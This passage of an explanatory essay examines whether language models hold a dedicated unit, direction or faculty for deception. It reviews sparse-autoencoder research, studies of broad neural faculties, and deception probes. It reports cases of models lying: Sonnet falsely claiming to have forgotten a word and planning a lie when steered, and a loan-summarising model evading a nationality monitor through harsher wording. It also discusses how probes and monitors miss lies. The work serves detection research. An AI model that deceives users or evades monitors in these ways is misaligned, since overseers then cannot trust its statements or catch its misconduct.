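If a model does use superposition, nobody knows its directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them from the activations alone. A researcher first runs the model on a large body of text and records the activations x at one point in the network. For each entry i in its dictionary, the autoencoder computes how active that entry is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

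It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary's directions in those amounts, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the w, b, c and d to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Multiplying by the length |d| prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by making every f tiny and every d enormous. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each token.

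No step in this procedure uses information about meaning. Researchers hope that the most compact description of the activations will also use the model's own concepts.

### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The method had worked on very small models by 2023. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

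Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In a test that used automated descriptions of 100 features and 100 neurons, the features were also easier to interpret on average.

Templeton and colleagues found many features related to deception. The features' labels include people fooling or tricking others, people lying about what they have done, institutions misleading the public, betrayal and double-crossing, and the contents of scam emails. Other models' dictionaries also contain multiple deception features. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that steering several separate deception features in Llama 3.3 70B changed how often the model claimed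 to be conscious.

By amplifying Sonnet's scam-email feature, the researchers could also steer it into writing a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. When they held a feature for secrecy at five times its highest recorded value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

In one experiment, Sonnet was asked to forget a word and, without any steering, falsely claimed that it had. A transformer cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Neither feature is labeled as representing deception. The researchers pushed the conflict feature well beyond its normal range,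 and it is unclear whether Sonnet represented its original claim as false.

Templeton and colleagues warned that finding such features in a model does not show that the model will act on them. They added that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A kind of deception that is rare in the autoencoder's training text could easily have no feature.

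### Whether the features belong to the model or the dictionary

The San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary has two counterparts in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. If deception splits in the same way, the number of deception features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features between dictionaries of different sizes. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Others mostly repeated, in finer detail, what the smaller dictionary already had. They also trained autoencoders on the directions in other autoencoders' dictionaries and found that many features broke down further. A feature for Einstein, for example,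 split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts that a smaller one keeps apart. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination and use only one at a time, which the training procedure encourages. Similarly, a large dictionary might have features for "lies told by salesmen" and "lies told by spouses" but no feature for lies in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

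Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and that people should pick the size that suits the task. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how many deception units a model has.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named a worse problem for monitoring, absorption, which arises when one concept implies another. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for deception and phishing, and phishing is always deceptive. If the autoencoder represented a phishing email with both features at strength 1, the training penalty would be proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. But it can instead learn a phishing feature that points along the sum of the two directions. That sum has length √2, so the phishing feature alone reconstructs the email just as well, and the penalty falls to about 1.41.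 The deception feature then does not activate on phishing emails.

In the paper's example, a feature in an autoencoder's dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short" because a separate feature for that word had absorbed the information. When the researchers removed the starts-with-S component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

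According to *SAEBench* (2025), such a feature might fire on 95% of the cases it should and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who checks the label by reading only the texts where the feature fires will never see the cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as something we might wrongly believe a feature tracks completely.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Many of the unshared features still had clear, accurate descriptions. A researcher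 could therefore find a convincing deception feature, train the autoencoder again from a different random start and fail to find it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations and most of the preservation of the model's predictions. The unstable features were more often about punctuation or fragments of words. They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed.

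If deception is a small region with several dimensions, such as who is deceiving, whom and how openly, different autoencoders may divide it up differently without any of them being wrong. In the same way, two surveyors can give different coordinates for the same town if one uses axes running north and east and the other uses axes running north-east and south-east.

This makes seed dependence much less worrying for a broad concept that the model uses often. It may still be a problem for very large dictionaries, because Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. Checking whether a given deception feature returns in ten new runs would be easy, and people who report such features should do it.

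### Comparisons with random and simpler methods

Readable features are weaker evidence than they appear, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting what autoencoders could learn. In one version, every dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Automated descriptions of this version's features scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for normal training. It was also about as good as a normally trained autoencoder for editing facts stored in the model. One feature from the restricted autoencoders appeared to represent words for kindness and other good traits.

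"Close to random" is a little misleading. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. Freezing the dictionary completely gave clearly worse results on the editing test, with scores of 0.57–0.62 compared with 0.72–0.74 for normal training. So dictionaries do learn something in training, but those that have learned rather little still get most of the score on the usual tests.

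The same team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The designs recovered almost only the most frequent directions, which is discouraging for anyone looking for rare forms of deception. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the whole approach.

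Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. They compared probes built on autoencoder features with probes built directly on the activations. Adding the feature-based probes to the available methods gave no consistent improvement, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

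Results for steering were also disappointing. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, and simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the features in that test had poor labels. They chose features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA, a method of retraining a model that takes little compute, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. Their result suggests that the problem was more with the labels than the features, which is a reason to distrust a feature whose only link to deception is an automatically written description.

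Defenders can fairly say that these comparisons don't test the method's main appeal, which is that a dictionary may reveal something nobody expected, while a probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues also compared features with directions made from one or two pairs of examples. In five of seven cases, the feature could steer the model usefully and the simpler direction could not. But they had picked all seven cases because feature steering worked on them, and they expected simpler methods to do better with more data.

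Most of the objections concern the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, not the view that concepts are directions. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression on the activations, a standard probe, as their baseline, and this probe finds a direction. If it recognises a concept as well as any combination of features does, that counts against sparse autoencoders but supports the view that the concept has a direction.

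### A reserved direction without a reserved place

If concepts are directions, a reserved unit for deception is possible, but it would be a direction with no fixed place in the network.

A concept's direction could be quite exclusive to that concept, even with superposition. Removing a direction from the activations also removes part of every other direction that overlaps with it. An unrelated concept with a cosine of 1/64 would lose only 1/4,096 of its squared length, which hardly matters. Related concepts are likely to overlap much more. If irony had a cosine of 0.5 with deception, removing deception's direction would also remove a quarter of irony's squared length.

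The brain-scan proposal on LessWrong would have trouble detecting a unit spread over many neurons, because it examines neurons one at a time. Suppose deception shifts the activations by a distance of 1 along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 neurons. Each neuron then changes by only 1/64. If each one normally fluctuates by about 0.1, independently of the others, the change would be too small to notice in a single neuron during a single reply. Fluctuations along the direction are also about 0.1, but the shift is ten times as large, so a monitor that measures activity along that direction would easily detect it.

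## The view that networks divide into broad faculties, as the brain does

Most of the brain's well-documented specialisations are broad. Neuroscientists have identified networks for language, demanding tasks such as arithmetic and logic, predicting how physical objects will behave, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel). They have not found a network for a narrow subject such as tax law. If language models divide their work in the same way, a model could have neurons for social reasoning in general but no neuron or direction reserved for fraud.

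The best evidence for this view comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which found that six language models relied on largely different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

### Earlier attempts to find faculties

Han and colleagues cite two precedents in much simpler networks. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained small networks on many tasks and found groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, and it split into a subnetwork for each. The researchers didn't design these divisions, but they did choose the tasks and teach them separately. A language model starts with a single task, predicting the next token, and any faculties have to emerge from that.

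AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for faculties in language models with a tool from neuroscience called a localizer. Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the two. When they set those units to zero, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead set the same number of random units to zero, the model still gave the usual ending. In all ten models they tested this way, removing the selected units lowered scores on language tests more than removing random ones did.

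The method worked much less well for other faculties. For theory of mind, the researchers compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map, which also misrepresents the world but is not a belief. For reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. They found specialised units for theory of mind in only four of ten models, and for reasoning in only three.

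A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. Removing the theory-of-mind units did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than removing random units, or even the least active ones. Removing the arithmetic units lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The localizer may be at fault, since it used only ten stories of each kind, but these results do not support the existence of a separate social faculty.

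Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. They argue that the localizer may have picked out a few units whose values are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Disturbing these units severely impairs the model, whatever their function.

This objection is stronger against the ablation than against the selection. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two conditions by its variability, so a unit does not rank higher just because all its values are large. But setting a unit with large values to zero could still do great damage, and a random sample would contain few such units. A control group of units with equally large values would show whether the size of the values explains the damage.

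The choice of units may also explain the mixed results. These studies examined the individual numbers in the residual stream after each block, where the architecture gives no axis a special status. Feed-forward neurons are more promising candidates.

### Separate circuits for form and function

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with those for "functional" tasks, such as remembering which object is in which box. They tested five models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on ten tasks. Each circuit contained just enough of the model's most influential connections to preserve at least 85% of its performance on the task.

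Researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The formal tasks therefore had no shared set of connections comparable to the brain's language network.

Running one task's circuit on another task gave the coarse view more support. A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the whole model, and 0 if it does no better than the model does on a corrupted prompt. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the tasks were of different kinds. Clustering the tasks by these scores separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. Still, a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance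 on another, so formal tasks share a faculty only in a weak sense.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

"Functional" abilities range from arithmetic to empathy, and Han and colleagues tried to divide them further. They used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Their six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

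Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are almost identical prompts with different right answers. For example, the right next word is "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". In one social task, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the model has to identify how Ali feels. The researchers kept only the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly.

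To find the neurons behind each answer, they used attribution patching. For every feed-forward neuron, they calculated

attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g

where z₁ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt and z₂ its activation on the alternative. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one rises as the neuron's activation rises.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6. A neuron that detects the plural equally well but doesn't influence the verb has a gradient of 0, so its attribution is 0. The attribution is also 0 for a neuron that strongly influences the verb but has the same activation on both prompts.

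The formula estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt. Actually replacing each neuron's activation separately in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take about 2.3 million runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that each neuron's effect is linear. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, slightly changing one has no effect, so both can have gradients near zero even though the model needs at least one of them. Han and colleagues therefore actually replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons.

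### What the most important neurons have in common

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, or 2,293,760 in all, so its top 0.1% is about 2,294 neurons. The number ranged from 1,311 to 2,523 in the other models.

The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% when they belonged to the same domain and 3.0% when they did not. Overlap is the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in at least one, without rescaling. For Llama, the averages were 11.7% and 3.3%. Since each set had 2,294 neurons, two tasks shared about 480 neurons within a domain and about 150 across domains.

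Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons, an overlap of 0.05%. Tasks from different domains share more than 60 times as many, so the faculties are far from separate. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because every task requires the model to turn the prompt into an answer at the same position in the text.

The division also weakens quickly when lower-ranked neurons are included. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, compared with 2.6% for random sets. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets tend to overlap more anyway, but the neurons that most clearly distinguish the domains are still a small minority of those involved.

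### What happens when researchers replace them

In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and tested the model on another. They replaced the neurons' activations with the values from the alternative version of the test prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains.

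| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

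Formal reasoning dominates the 25.9-point average because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points. Several of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words, so one would expect them to share neurons.

The small effects across domains show only that the replaced neurons don't carry the information that decides the answer. The model may still need them for the task. When the researchers replace the language neurons during an addition problem, they use the values those neurons have on a nearly identical addition problem. A neuron that helps the model read both problems will have almost the same value in each, so replacing it changes little, even if the model could not read the problems without it.

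Setting the neurons to zero tests more directly whether a model needs them, though it can also damage the model by giving it activations it never normally has. When Han and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the division still appeared, but the effects were much smaller. Zeroing language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. Zeroing social reasoning neurons lowered them by 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points elsewhere.

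Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while zeroing the neuron only removes its contribution. This difference matters because a unit reserved for a behaviour has to be necessary for it. Replacing the activations of the strongest neurons from one social task can push the model towards wrong answers on another, but the model does nearly as well when those neurons are zeroed.

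Larger ablations have more visible effects. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain, about 88,000 in this model, and asked the model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. It described the physics correctly but in faulty grammar when its language neurons were zeroed, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, although it comes from a single question.

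### Whether the neurons share reasoning or vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so their neurons might overlap for that reason alone. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains. Guessing would solve 25%, but GPT-2 did worse because it usually chose the same answer for both versions of a prompt. Its neurons for language tasks were distinct from those for the other tasks, but its neurons for different kinds of reasoning were mostly not distinct from one another.

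This is good evidence that similar prompts do not automatically produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern comes from reasoning, because GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and knows much less about the world. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

The researchers also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. When a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, the groups came close to matching the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. But when the researchers controlled for that measure, being in the same domain raised the overlap between two tasks by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three cruder measures. Similarity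 of meaning may therefore account for a fair amount of the overlap.

Neither check properly accounts for the fact that tasks in the same domain often have similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic or emotions in the social tasks. Attribution patching examined the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers, and most of the important neurons were in the middle and later layers. Some of them may only promote particular words, as the "say a capital" neuron described earlier does. The GPT-2 results cannot rule this out, because a model that rarely changes its answer would need few neurons that change it.

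The physical tasks are the best evidence against this explanation. The answers are "floats" and "sinks" in one and "melt" and "freeze" in another, yet the physical tasks overlapped nearly as much as the formal ones.

### How closely the division matches the brain

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's, but they assumed part of that match. They assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists know about the corresponding brain network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. For example, judging whether someone behaved appropriately plausibly draws on the theory-of-mind network, but that remains a hypothesis.

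The models' faculties also aren't located in separate layers. The important neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and later layers, and only the language neurons are found in substantial numbers in the early ones. Damage to a patch of cortex can be expected to affect one faculty more than others, whereas damage to a whole layer of a language model would affect all four.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, compare models with brains more directly. They used prompts or extra training to turn three models into "experts" in six domains, including numerical and social processing. They then tested how well each expert's activations predicted the brain activity of people following stories or reading short passages. Experts tended to rank above chance at predicting activity in the matching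 brain regions in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in 12. This suggests that a model trained on text has information relevant to several of the brain's faculties. It is weak evidence about whether the model keeps that information in separate neurons, since a prompt about people could change activity throughout the network.

### The weakness of the social domain

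Of the four faculties, social reasoning matters most for deception, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Replacing the neurons for one social task lowered performance on the other social tasks by 7.9 points, the smallest drop within any domain. Replacing neurons from other domains lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much. Neither comparison for the social domain was statistically significant in the main ablation experiment (p = 0.074 and 0.146), although the difference in neuron overlap was.

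One possible reason is that social reasoning is not a single faculty in these models. The nine tasks range from inferring an emotion to recognising which person is another's boss. An overlap of 8.6% means two social tasks typically share only about 16% of their most important neurons.

The boundary of the social faculty is also uncertain. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence from ablation in 13 models that they integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The results can depend heavily on the localizer, the method used to find the units. The paper's estimate for one of its main predictions was 0.59 with one localizer and 0.14 with another.

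### From social reasoning to fraud

None of the 46 tasks tests whether a model can recognise a lie or tell one. The closest are one about what Ali believes after looking inside or outside a bakery and one about moral judgement. A few of the moral examples involve dishonesty, such as letting a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, but the model only has to say whether the behaviour is moral.

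Even if a network clearly had a social faculty, we would still know little about whether it had neurons reserved for fraud. Neurons for social reasoning would be active in stories about friendship and grief as well as fraud, so their activity would be a poor sign of fraud. Deception may also draw on other faculties, since the figures on a fraudulent invoice have to add up and the supplier's story has to be physically possible. If so, removing the social neurons might make a model's lies less convincing without stopping them.

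The results do not rule out specialisation finer than broad faculties, because two tasks in the same domain still have mostly different top neurons. But attribution patching will produce a top 0.1% for any task. A list of 2,294 neurons for recognising fraud would therefore be very weak evidence by itself that the network reserves those neurons for fraud.

The same method could test whether a model has a separate faculty for fraud. One minimal pair could describe a consultant who bills a client for 40 hours, having knowingly worked 40 in one version and 25 in the other, and ask the model whether the bill is honest. Other tasks could involve used cars, charity appeals and tax returns, with different answer words so that any overlap in neurons is not merely a response to the word "fraud". Researchers would also need tasks about honest mistakes, such as a consultant who misread the timesheet.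 If the fraud tasks shared many more neurons with one another than with the honest mistakes and the rest of social reasoning, the division into four faculties would be too coarse. If they did not, the model might still understand fraud well without having a separate faculty for it.

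## The view that deception is not one thing inside a model

A bookkeeping system that stores due dates and payment dates doesn't need a field for lateness, because programs can calculate lateness from the two dates. One program can compare them to print a reminder, and another can compare them differently to work out interest. Someone who searched the database for a "late" column would find nothing, although the system handles late payments.

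Sceptics suspect that language models have no neuron, direction or faculty for deception. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker says, what the speaker believes, and what the listener will conclude. A model could represent all of these and combine them differently each time. A detector that worked on one kind of lie might well then fail on another.

A model's words alone do not show which process produced them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may aim to keep the user engaged, which is easier if the user is hopeful.

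### Reflexes and strategies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the most careful version of the conceptual argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They adapt a scale that biologists use for animal deception. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead when threatened, which is a response to circumstances but probably not a plan. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes.

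It is often hard to tell a reflex from a plan. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit.

The same problem arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired a habit, because the training was so narrow.

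Habitual and planned deception may not look alike inside a network. Smith and colleagues expect that, by default, the simpler kinds of deception will each have their own mechanism. A study that pools habitual and planned deception to look for a single deception unit could therefore miss a mechanism shared only by the planned cases.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

A lie, as defined earlier, requires the model to represent its statement as false. Smith and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs are far less stable than a person's. When they gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get the model to say it was Gemini. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

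Other apparent lies look more like fiction. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who answers the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. The reply counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, though the model may have been playing a character, as an actor does on stage, without trying to fool anyone.

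In another test, a user told Google's Gemma 3 that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which is unusual for deception. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

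These examples are a problem for everyone who studies lying in models, including the sceptics. If a dataset labelled "lies" also contains fiction, altered beliefs and awkward refusals, a probe that flags only half of it may be classifying the examples correctly. Poor results on such data do not show that real lies have nothing in common.

### Whether lies need a shared mechanism

Smith and colleagues also consider what would have to be true of a model for a detector to work on lies it was not trained on. In the easiest case, the model has a deception feature that must become active whenever the model deceives. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, no matter who made them, would also help a great deal.

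At the other extreme, they imagine a giant table of stored replies, some of which happen to mislead. Nothing in the table's internal codes would distinguish the misleading entries, so learning to recognise some would not help in recognising the others.

A chess program is a more realistic example. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that the piece behind it can attack. A program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations may play many discovered attacks, each found by a separate search, without any part of the program representing the idea. An opponent may still learn to expect them.

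Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite like this. The comparison is also weaker because a language model has read about lies, so it probably represents the concept of lying, whether or not it uses that concept when it lies. Today's models usually need to write out the plan for a complicated scheme in their reasoning first, which gives such schemes a common feature that a monitor can detect, but a simple lie in a short answer needs no such plan.

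### When a probe learns something else

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a related doubt about probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. If a probe detects whether the model takes a statement to be true, adding "not" to the statement should reverse the probe's output. They tested probes that other researchers had trained on simple true and false sentences. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes misclassified even the negations of sentences they were trained on.

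A probe can do well on its training data by tracking anything that coincides with truth there. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also familiar and contains two words that often occur together. "Paris is not in France" is false but contains the same pair. High accuracy on sentences like the first therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs.

Natarajan and colleagues also cite Levy's 2024 investigation of a well-known type of lie detector. The detector caught most lies but raised many false alarms, and it seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

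### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues then measured how much a deception probe depends on how researchers train it. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B a true statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after one to pretend to be deceptive. They trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received, leaving out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe could not use the completed fact.

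The team trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the subject. But the probes may partly detect the instruction itself, since only the instruction differed in training. The wording of the instruction explains 70.6% of the variance, but this doesn't show that the model has many kinds of deception. Even if it had exactly one, the wording would still explain most of the variance, because some instructions would evoke that deception clearly and others would not.

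The researchers wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. When they used the best of the 16 types for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797.

They picked those matched probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is too optimistic. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.03. The best of the 16 will then score about 0.75 on average, by luck.

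Luck probably doesn't explain all of this, though. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe for the matching type ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about three expected by chance, so matching helps, but not consistently.

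The standard probe did worst on a part of MASK in which the model knows the relevant facts and its role puts pressure on it to lie. The probe's AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. A probe based on overt lies classified the same answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

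Probe scores for 15 of the 16 types of deception fell into three correlated groups. The tightest group contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. Two looser groups covered the other nine, and counterfeiting stood alone. Forgery was oddly grouped with white lies and not with counterfeiting, which suggests that the groups partly reflect how the instructions were worded. According to the paper, the probes may share a general signal of deceptive intent, because many different probes did well on several of the new datasets.

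### Lies with and without an instruction

In most experiments, researchers tell the model to lie, but the lies that matter in practice usually come without an instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts also included an instruction to deceive, while others included only a reason to. The model could deceive by making something up (fabrication) or by leaving something out (omission).

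For each setting, Luikham found a direction by subtracting the average activations for honest replies from those for deceptive ones. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The two directions therefore overlap, but only about a quarter of the squared length of one lies along the other. We would expect this if lying had a shared core and a large part that depended on the situation.

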